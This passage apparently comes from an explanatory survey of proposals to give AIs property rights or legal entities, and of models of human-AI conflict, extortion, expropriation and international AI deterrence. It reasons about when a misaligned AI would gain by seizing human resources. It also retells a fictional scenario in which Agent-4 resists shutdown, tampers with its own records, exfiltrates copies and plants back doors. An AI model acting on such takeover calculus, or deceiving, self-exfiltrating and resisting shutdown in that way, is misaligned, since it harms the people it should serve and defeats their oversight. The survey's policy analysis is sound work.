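The figure of 1,667 exchanges is based on valuing a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later trades less would generally just increase the number of rounds that peace requires. That holds only if the reduction is very small. If each round is worth 95% of the one before, an endless series of trades starting at 3 is worth 60 in total, so no number of rounds will reach 5,000. To exceed 5,000, each round has to be worth more than 99.94% of the one before. This is less demanding if the rounds are short. With one trade a day, it means valuing a trade a year from now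 at about 80% of a trade today.

The same sum shows what happens if human work loses its value. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a round to an AI, and each later round is worth 95% of the one before. The total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

If human labour becomes a tenth as useful, each round starts from 0.1 and the total is 2. For an AI that values the whole world at 100, this lowers the chance of success needed to make a seizure worthwhile from 20% to 2%.

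An AI might anticipate this. If it expects human labour to lose nine-tenths of its value after 20 rounds, trade is worth about 13.5 to it today. It would need a chance of success above 13.5% to gain by attacking at once, but it could instead trade peacefully for 20 rounds and attack when a 2% chance was enough. Rights would then only delay the attack, though the delay might still be valuable if people used it to strengthen their defences.

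It would be worse if both sides knew when trade would end. In the last round, an attack brings 5,000 and an honest exchange only 3, so both sides would attack. Knowing this, each would want to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful outcome therefore requires that nobody knows when trade will end.

### Whether humans will have anything to sell

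Humans could stay useful for a while by being better than AIs at some jobs, such as delicate manual work. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to disappear eventually. They put more hope in *comparative advantage*, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything.

Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would give up $500 of legal work to do it. An accountant would need an hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, even if robots could do the work better, because controlling the robots would use computing power that it could use to find primes. In return, it might give people medicines that it can design easily.

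This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need specialised AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can keep its human workers without giving any up. But people do need energy, so if energy is scarce, an AI that is more efficient than its human workers would do better to dismiss them and take their power stations. Salib and Goldstein note that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce resource again.

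Comparative advantage shows that hiring people can be better than leaving them idle. But an AI strong enough to seize resources could also take people's land and electricity for itself. It would prefer trade only if human work were worth more to it than everything it would gain by taking those resources, after allowing for the destruction and risk of a war.

### Duties that come with the rights

Rights would also let an AI save money and buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs strong enough for this to matter would attack even without rights, so granting rights makes war less likely in their model. But granting rights could also make a later war much harder for humans to win.

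They propose duties to reduce this danger. The law might forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and might require them to report how they use their computers. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helps an AI become ungovernable, because it may do no immediate damage. Fines and bans could deter an AI that has property and customers to lose. Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and full privacy.

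Humans could also make conquest less rewarding. An emergency system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover might hurt AIs badly while doing people only modest harm. Its builders would have to keep AIs from disabling it and make sure it didn't go off by mistake.

### Why humans and AIs might fight anyway

Wars are wasteful, so even enemies usually have a reason to settle. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model from international relations to ask why they sometimes don't. In the model, AIs and humans dispute a stock of resources. A war destroys a fraction d of it, and the winner takes the rest. If the AIs' chance of winning is p, war is worth p × (1 − d) to them and (1 − p) × (1 − d) to humans. If p is 50% and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 40% of the original stock from fighting. Any division that gives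 the AIs between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than war.

A deal becomes impossible if the two sides are too confident. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the AIs put their chance of winning at 70% while humans put theirs at 60%. The AIs will then want at least 56% of the original resources and humans at least 48%, which adds up to 104%. With losses of a fifth, a peaceful division exists only if the two estimates add up to no more than 125%.

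Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test of its abilities is little help in predicting the winner. No war of this kind has ever been fought, and biological or chemical weapons might not harm an AI. People who think of AIs as docile servants may not believe that humans could lose. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

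Even if humans and AIs agreed about the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose the AIs have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but will have an 80% chance once they become more capable. Humans can expect 56% from fighting now. If they wait, the AIs could later demand a new division that leaves humans as little as 16%. The AIs might sincerely promise not to, but nobody could hold them to it. Humans therefore have a reason to attack first, and AIs that realise this have a reason to attack even sooner. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a similar shift in power.

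Gradual changes in power are less dangerous than sudden ones because they give the two sides time to adjust their agreement. Goldstein also points out that some agreements would shift power between the two sides. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves would do the same to humans.

If a war did start, it might have no natural limits. Human armies often stop at a river or a border, or spare each other's civilians, because both sides recognise the limit and can retaliate if the other crosses it. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own for humans to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

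Goldstein suggests better tests of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve and a clear separation between military and civilian AIs. He also considers giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. The limits on improvement address the danger of a sudden shift most directly, but somebody would still have to enforce them against developers, and against AIs that regard them as a demand to stay weak.

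### Would misaligned AIs obey good laws?

Matthew Barnett, who supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal, thinks it would work for most misaligned AIs. He argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the first misaligned agents will be too weak to take over the world, and that they will hide their goals if people can delete them for revealing them. The right to own property and trade would let them pursue those goals openly. He adds that the policy has little downside if alignment turns out to be easy, since an aligned AI could give its earnings to the humans it cares about.

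The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that people could also stop burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for ways to get it secretly.

Barnett replied with the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it had human-level abilities, it would risk being switched off if it stole, and then it couldn't make paperclips. If the law lets it buy metal and run a factory, it will get more paperclips by obeying the law than by stealing. A few AIs might want to steal for its own sake, but most goals don't require anyone to suffer.

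Byrnes answered that the AI would get more paperclips if it could own a factory and also start a pandemic, which wouldn't make AIs sick, whenever that was profitable. He imagined an AI whose human business partners keep interfering in its work, and which could double its wealth by killing them. If it has a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it would have if it stayed honest. The crime would be unprofitable only if the police caught more than half of such criminals or somebody reduced what they stood to gain.

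Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, whose work also underlies Goldstein's model, to argue that rational opponents prefer a bargain to a fight. Byrnes pointed out that the bargain might be extortion. The AI could offer not to release the virus in return for a large payment, then demand more money five minutes later. As humans lost power, the offers would get worse. Barnett accepted that extortion might happen but thought humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth.

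He also argued that humans would have less to fear as they became less important, just as modern people rarely attack hunter-gatherers because hunter-gatherers don't stand in their way. This comparison isn't very reassuring if the hunter-gatherers live on land that other people want.

Their deepest disagreement was about why law works among humans. Barnett thinks people mostly avoid fraud and violence because these seldom benefit them. When cheating does benefit people, it spreads, as it did when students discovered that ChatGPT could write their homework. Societies then change the rules. He sees property and contracts as inventions people adopted because they were useful, so AIs facing similar problems should adopt them too.

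Byrnes thinks this leaves out most of what holds a society together. Most people never consider murder, so they don't calculate whether they could get away with it. They care about acting in ways that the people they respect would approve of. He estimates that about 1% of people lack this motive. The other 99% include nearly all police officers, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors, who will enforce a rule even when doing so is against their own interests. If everyone were indifferent to norms, any of these officials might use their access to weapons or money to steal.

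Suppose a conviction requires five officials to do their jobs honestly, and each acts independently of the others. If each is honest 99% of the time, all five are honest in about 95% of cases, but if each takes a bribe half the time, all five are honest in only about 3%.

Another commenter answered that companies, and states at war, pursue their interests about as ruthlessly as AIs might, and that institutions have often restrained them. Byrnes replied that companies also write their own regulations and sell cigarettes. He added that companies are run by humans, who, unlike AIs, need breathable air, and that many AIs with identical goals might coordinate far better than any bureaucracy.

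Barnett's argument is strongest for the period he begins with, when misaligned AIs are weak and humans still staff the courts and police. A paperclip-making AI would then face judges who care about the law for its own sake. An order among AIs wouldn't have those human judges, so it would need either AIs that also care about the rules or a system of checks that works even if every enforcer is looking for a chance to steal.

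### Companies that AIs run

A court also has to know whom to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, tell the story of a man who lets an AI improve his home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and hire a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the AI that approved the connection to the contractor.

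Suing the owner, if the police can find one, won't always prevent such harm. An owner who takes reasonable care may still be unable to predict or watch everything an agent does. The law would then need to give the AI itself a reason to behave. The threat of deleting one copy may not deter an AI whose goal survives in other copies.

Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue, and be sued. A public registry lists its human owners. Every official act, such as signing a contract or spending money, requires a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AIs.

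Because an A-corp owns property, its AIs have a reason to work out which copies and models make up one agent, so the law doesn't have to decide. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and its manager lets ten other AIs make purchases. If one of them cheats a supplier out of $50,000, the supplier can sue the A-corp. The manager then has less to spend on computers and on its own goals, so it has a reason to check the AIs it employs and dismiss any whose goals differ from its own. An A-corp that does this badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with fairly consistent goals, so that fines can influence them even if none of their AIs cares about the law.

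Registration would work only if unregistered AIs found it hard to do business. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AIs to show a certificate in significant transactions and businesses to check it, much as banks must identify their customers. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Countries would also need to recognize each other's A-corps.

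This proposal is more cautious than giving rights directly to AIs, and it offers them less. The human owners could take all of an A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. Arbel and colleagues think a sensible owner might instead let a successful AI use some of the assets for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. But if that depends on the owner's goodwill, the AI has less to lose by seizing resources than an AI with secure property of its own, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein set out to solve.

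An A-corp might also behave well for years, then use its wealth against people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues answer that misaligned AIs will try to gather resources with or without A-corps. If the legal route is attractive, they are more likely to gather them where regulators can watch and courts can confiscate what they own. A steady legal income also makes rebellion less tempting. Managers would have to find ways to detect disloyal AIs on their own staff, and people could use the same methods to inspect the A-corps. Other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have a reason to help stop a rebel.

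Confiscation is a realistic threat while an A-corp's money is in a bank and its computers are in somebody else's building, but it becomes less so as A-corps acquire their own power stations, factories and robots. A court could still order it, but would need someone strong enough to carry out the order. By then that might mean other A-corps, which would have a clear interest in protecting the market they trade in, but less in protecting humans who no longer had much to sell.

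## 2025–2026: Whether an order among AIs would protect human property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect peace to last as long as AIs have a use for human work. Assadi thinks AIs would have a reason to respect human property even if people produced nothing and lived entirely on their investments.

In his AXRP interview, he says an AI should be able to own property once it has goals that persist from one situation to the next. It could then refuse work, demand wages, and buy shares, bonds or land. Nobody could own the AI itself, but people could still own land, chip makers and most other companies. He isn't proposing these rights for the chatbots of early 2026.

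A company that trained such an AI would recover its costs only if the AI chose to hand over some of its pay. Assadi sees this as an advantage because it gives companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that anyone who can train an AI to give its wages away hardly needs property rights for protection. Assadi answered that the values of later AIs may drift, and that people will then want a system that protects what they own.

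### Why AIs might spare owners who produce nothing

Property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the US Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Seizing the property would give every other American about $3,000. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason nobody proposes this is that people in other states would fear losing their property too. A restaurant owner in Ohio would wonder whether Ohio was next and stop spending money on the kitchen. As others did the same, there would soon be less to buy with the $3,000.

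His real example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of taking over industry without compensation, requisitioning grain and moving towards abolishing money. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the damage done by expropriation alone. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone who had any, so AIs that robbed only humans might do much less harm to their own economy.

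Assadi cites hunter-gatherers, who mostly don't have secure property, as evidence that it is a convention and not an instinct. A skilled hunter who refuses to share his kill faces ridicule, then exile, and occasionally murder. The modern convention of secure property will already be in place when AIs enter the economy.

Filan suggested on AXRP that AIs could draw a line between those who still do useful work and those who don't. Assadi replied that most AIs will eventually stop doing useful work too. An AI that designs the best engines will lose its customers when a newer model designs better ones, and from then on it will live on its savings, just as humans do. In the earlier formula for the fear of being next, q becomes the AI's chance of becoming obsolete, which may be close to 100%. Robbing those who no longer do useful work would then set a precedent that puts the AI's own savings in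 grave danger.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that can upgrade itself or leave its property to a successor that shares its goals. Assadi answered that people might find ways to upgrade themselves too, though he doesn't rely on this.

Some AIs might be so far ahead that they never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they would still have to worry about their workforce. Suppose the leading AIs do 60% of the world's work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. The leaders seize human property that brings in 2% of the world's income. If this frightens the weaker AIs into working 10% less, total output falls by 4%, so the seizure doesn't pay. Filan pointed out that the leaders could also destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. But the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and the leaders might still need small, cheap models for repetitive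 jobs.

### Other conventions AIs could choose

The case for human property fails if AIs can switch to a different convention cheaply. Assadi considers three.

A single superintelligent AI might come to own everything. It would have no other owners to reassure, so robbing humans would set no precedent that mattered. To reach that position, it would have to get far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly by improving its own software. Whether it could do so depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because more efficient AIs supply the effort for a still larger improvement, whereas progress slows if r is below 1.

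Assadi gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But the supply of chips and data was also growing, and during a sudden leap AIs would have only the chips that already existed. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of such a leap at 5–10%. He accepts that property rights would be of little use if one AI leapt ahead of everybody.

Property might instead belong only to agents that cooperate far better than humans can. AIs that never had trouble cooperating wouldn't need property rights, since these rights exist to settle who gets what. Assadi doubts that cooperation will ever be that easy. An AI may have to reveal secrets to prove how strong it is, and it can't easily bind its future self to a promise. Sharing code is of limited help, because nobody can read a neural network the way an engineer reads an ordinary program. Two AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot"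 to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it.

Even if AIs cooperate much better than people, Assadi expects them to deal with humans at whatever level humans can understand. A man who sells ice cream on the beach may have no idea how Amazon organises itself, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Ants are different, in an example Assadi borrows from Katja Grace. They could clean the insides of pipes for people, but people can't trade with them because nobody can explain the offer to an ant.

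The ice cream seller also has the protection of a government that would stop Amazon from robbing him, but under an AI order, the AIs would be that government.

The remaining possibility is a rule that protects only AIs. Assadi argues that most ways of dividing the world into two groups have never led to a war, and he sees no special reason for AIs to unite against humans. AIs and people may come to work together in many rival organisations. He thinks people would create the division if they kept AIs as slaves, because every AI would then have the same grievance. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804, when the country's first ruler ordered the killing of all the remaining French.

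This argument holds only if AIs and humans mix for a long time before human work loses its value. Assadi expects them to, because AIs have been brilliant at some tasks and hopeless at others, so each side needs the other. His examples of tasks AIs did badly date from 2025. The faster AIs overcome such weaknesses, the less time the two sides have to become entangled.

### A rule for AIs alone

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this kind of argument in September 2025, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours don't start locking their doors. They argued that AIs could likewise see robbing a human and robbing an AI as unrelated acts. Two AIs could promise never to take each other's property without agreeing that slow, weak humans own most of the Earth.

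Filan made a similar point about pigs, which people eat without worrying that AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. He also thought it mattered that animals don't keep to any rule against killing.

AIs may not have to guess at one another's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one AI could inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal, or redesign itself so that its honesty is easy to check. If that proved too hard, the two could oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. People could do none of this, since they couldn't propose a trustworthy design for the joint AI or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

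The less humans own, the better the inspection must be. By the earlier formula, if humans own 5% of all wealth, inspection has to convince each AI only that its own risk of being robbed later is below 5%. If humans own 0.01%, it has to convince each AI that the risk is below 0.01%. AIs wouldn't need inspection if the line between humans and AIs were as obvious to them as the line between hens and neighbours is to the farmer.

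Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. The mice make decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. Few people would expect this arrangement to last, though nobody could predict the date of the revolution. Assadi could fairly answer that people, unlike mice, understand contracts. The comparison is still relevant because humans start out owning nearly everything, and the members of an AI order that began from that division would have a great deal to gain by abolishing it.

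Several other writers doubt that ownership would hold. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, rejects the idea that people will keep control of a competitive AI economy just because they owned the capital at the start. *On Owning Galaxies* argues against the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. *Dos Capital* questions why anyone expects private property to survive on that scale, and finds this especially odd in people who also want heavy taxes on wealth.

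Taxes could deprive humans of their property without any theft. If AIs held most of the votes, they could tax land according to what a data centre would pay for it. A couple whose garden had room for several hundred server racks might then have to sell it. AIs' fear of being next would protect the couple less here, because an AI that makes good use of its land can afford the tax and has no reason to oppose it. The couple could keep the garden only if their investments grew faster than the tax.

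### Retirees, Cherokees and Tasmanians

Hanson had compared future humans to retirees. Assadi doesn't want to rely on this comparison, because people have special norms about old people. AIs that expect to become obsolete might want retirement to be secure, but they wouldn't necessarily feel affection for the retired.

People with severe disabilities are a harder test, since most healthy people don't expect to become severely disabled. The Nazi regime murdered large numbers of disabled people and met protests from their families. At least some of this resistance came from affection, which an order of indifferent AIs would lack.

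The treatment of the Cherokees bears more directly on property. Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to take up modern farming, which needs much less land than hunting, so that the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokees did so and set up a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke American promises to them and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were worse.

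He may be right about the wars, but the removal of the Cherokees did not make white Americans fear for their own farms. For generations, the same legal system reliably protected white people's property and let them own slaves, and it took a civil war to end slavery. That system looks much like the rule for AIs alone.

Filan also took the story as a reason to worry that one seizure makes the next easier to excuse. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 0.5% chance of taking some human property, the chance that at least one does is 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

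Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies, though scholars dispute which ones. Europeans arrived around 1800. After a brief colonial war, they removed the remaining Tasmanians to a penal colony, where most of them died. Another community, descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters, survived.

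Assadi stresses that the technology gap was enormous and that Tasmanians and Europeans had never shared a legal system. Because both were true, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. If the technology gap did, a shared legal system would protect humans only until AIs were equally far ahead. The Cherokees faced a much smaller gap and had agreements with the government, but they lost their land too.

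If governments give AIs property rights, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10%. Without those rights, he thinks it might be twice as high. A large part of the remaining risk comes from a single AI leaping ahead of everybody else.

He also points out that most conquerors have left the people they conquered with something. The British allowed some Indian royal houses to keep their lands. According to a Mongol chronicle, the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until a nobleman named Yelü Chucai suggested taxing them instead.

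### Why a thief might leave something behind

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026; first released in November 2025) turns Yelü Chucai's advice into a model. It assumes a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

As long as humans can punish the AI, threatening to do so deters theft if they would be better off punishing it than accepting the theft. Suppose a theft costs them 30. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs 10, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If it costs 50, they will accept the theft, so the AI will steal.

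Thompson then makes the AI too strong for anyone to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals in neighbouring areas. People can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI must now choose between stealing everything, which drives people away, and *skimming*, taking little enough that they stay.

Let S be what the AI gets from stealing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it gets each year from skimming. Let δ be the AI's patience, the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

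T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δ × s / (1 − δ)

or, more simply, if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI that values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's gets a total of 400 from skimming and 190 from stealing. An AI that values next year's zinc at only 50% gets 80 from skimming and 110 from stealing, so it steals.

Thompson next considers humans who cannot leave a single AI that has no rivals. The same formula applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. The AI taxes people instead of robbing them, and it might limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that they produce more.

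Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can have backups and no natural lifespan. He warns that building AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers favour, may produce especially destructive thieves. That is a good reason not to give a short-sighted AI great power, but a much weaker objection to the tools Carlsmith had in mind, which check a program for back doors and then stop.

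In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves very little to steal. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 40, the AI will pay as long as it values a delayed delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one.

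The worst outcome therefore requires three conditions to hold together. Humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

This result concerns survival and does little to protect property. The skimming AI takes 40 every year and gives nothing in return, so it is seizing property every year. Thompson says the reasoning also covers slavery, since a patient owner would give its slaves food, education and medical care to the extent that this made them more productive.

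### If the mine runs without people

In the numerical example, robbery leaves the AI with only 10 a year afterwards because people produce the zinc. If robots could work the same mines and bring in 50 a year, the AI would tax the miners rather than take the mines only if δ were at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible because δ is always below 1. An AI that values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's would get 550 from taking the mines and 400 from taxing the miners. More patience would widen the difference, so patience, one of the three protections, would start to work against humans.

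The other two would also weaken, because a rival AI has no reason to compete for refugees who bring nothing it wants, and a threat to stop working has no effect on an AI that doesn't need the work.

Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that people stay useful. Comparative advantage has the same limit here as in Salib and Goldstein's argument. A mining town needs land and electricity. If the AI is short of either and robots can do the same work with less of it, the AI does better without the town.

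Thompson argues briefly that an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But an AI that does not need human labour could still want the land under a city, and people could pay it only with something it values. The assumption that humans produce something the AI wants looks reasonable for the first years after AIs overtake people, but the model gives no reason to expect it to last once machines can do physical work more cheaply than people can.

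Assadi's argument applies even if humans produce nothing, but it assumes many owners who fear one another. Neither argument shows that people would be protected under a single AI that rules them and doesn't want their work.

### A treaty among AIs that want different things

A fictional scenario from early 2026 describes another way for humans to get a share, in which an AI on their side bargains for it. It reworks *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast written as a story, with two main changes to its assumptions. The leading AI companies are more closely matched, and the most dangerous AI resists when its makers try to shut it down.

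That AI is Agent-4, which belongs to the leading American company. It has long-term goals that its makers don't share, and it expects them to find out. Because it helps run the company's computer security, it can let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy allies with the country's leading AI, which is also misaligned. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work together at every stage of the Chinese company's research, so neither can easily betray the other. The Chinese AI, much improved by the partnership, becomes Deep-2.

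The US government makes Agent-4 and Elara-3, another American company's AI, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts can't be sure about either. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then it has smuggled copies of itself out, and it soon spreads them across the internet. It offers to help governments against American domination, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Some put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it hides back doors in the military software of others.

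Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10%. They don't expect it to improve, because the United States has much more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war, they contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets the rights to 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

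The weaker side, Agent-4 and Deep-2, gets 75% of space in this bargain because it is willing to gamble. An AI that cares only about the average result values a 10% chance of winning everything as much as a guaranteed 10% of everything. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a modest share for certain than risk losing everything. An order among AIs that grew out of such bargains would favor the members that minded a catastrophe least.

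Somebody then has to enforce the deal, since Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to ignore it. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, with the treaty built into its goals. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. Then they fit the large data centres with devices that let inspectors check what the servers are doing. They also lift the limits on cables and gradually bring the data centres back online. The public believes the treaty is only about arms control. Apart from the AIs, only a few top US officials know about the division of space.

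Consensus-1 is the kind of jointly built AI that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Humans have a place in its rules because Elara-3 helped write them and because American computing power made war unattractive to the other side, not because of any respect for existing property. Deep-2 bargains for itself, so China's rulers have no loyal AI at the negotiations, and Elara-3's side later helps overthrow them.

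The arrangement is also far from an order among equals, because one AI now runs on most of the world's chips and controls the means to enforce the treaty. The three AIs that designed it are fairly sure, but not certain, that they gave it the right goals, and it is hard to see who could correct a mistake.

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. The scenario's author thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and doesn't know whether this was because a single enforcer is really needed or because of a lack of imagination.

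The outcome for humans depends most of all on Elara-3's alignment. If it had also been misaligned, the three AIs could have made the same bargain, built the same enforcer and divided up Earth along with everything else.

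## 2025–2026: Whether governments and firms can enforce rules with AI help

In the story of Consensus-1, AIs negotiate the treaty that decides humanity's future. Two plans from 2025 and 2026 would have governments act sooner, while people can still check what their AIs are doing. Under one, states threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. Under the other, the United States and China agree to a treaty.

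### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival state came close to building a superintelligent AI, other governments would have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. If the rival lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, the AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, and the rival could then dictate terms to everybody else.

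The paper calls this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still strike back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI version already exists, because data centres are easy to sabotage, and that it can work without long treaty negotiations.

A government could begin by spying, for example through a flaw in the phones or office chat program that the rival's researchers use. It could then secretly spoil the AI's training by corrupting the data or making chips fail. Training often goes wrong anyway, so the victim might blame bad luck. If that wasn't enough, the government could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Burying the data centre offers limited protection. By the paper's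 estimate, construction would take three to five times as long and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and the government could sabotage the site during construction.

The threat restrains a government only if its rivals can see the project, seem willing to attack it and are able to stop it.

Satellites can find a giant data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving chatbot customers or training an AI that automates AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is building a forbidden model. That would protect trade secrets better than a human inspector, who would remember the code. But the inspecting and inspected governments would both have to trust the AI, and each would have a good reason to tamper with it.

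It is harder to establish whether states would be willing to attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. AI also improves in many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. The paper proposes making clear in advance how attacks may escalate from one kind to another, so that nobody mistakes the hacking of a data centre for the start of a war, and building data centres far from cities. According to Longterm Wiki, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have objected that rivals may not be able to observe enough, that the red lines are unclear and that attacks could escalate.

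Even if bombs destroy the project's computers, the project may not end. The researchers still know what they have learned, and they may have hidden a copy of the AI's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

Some invented numbers show how reliable all this has to be. Suppose a government would gain 100 by reaching superintelligence first and lose 30 if a rival sabotaged the attempt. If q is the chance that the rival stops it, the attempt pays on average as long as

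(1 − q) × 100 > q × 30

which is true whenever q is below about 77%. If seeing, willingness and ability each have an independent 80% chance of being in place, q is only 51%, and the government should go ahead. Each would need a chance of about 92% to deter it.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. But a standoff based on sabotage needs much of the same verification, since a government must know what its rival is doing to decide when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They present the standoff as temporary, and say governments that want the benefits of better AI will have a reason to let inspectors in.

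Sabotage also would not deter an AI that had already escaped, because there would be no government to threaten. The paper imagines such an AI copying itself to scattered data centres and paying for them with stolen cryptocurrency, which North Korea also uses to fund its projects. To keep dangerous AIs out of reckless hands, the paper proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence, cameras would confirm that the chips were still in place, and a chip could lock itself if it crossed a forbidden border.

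### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a scenario built around a treaty that its six authors call Plan A. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors and a former OpenAI researcher, discussed it in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who report that the authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

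In the scenario, the United States and China sign the agreement in 2029, about a year before they would otherwise have built superintelligence. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and can check what the other's companies are doing.

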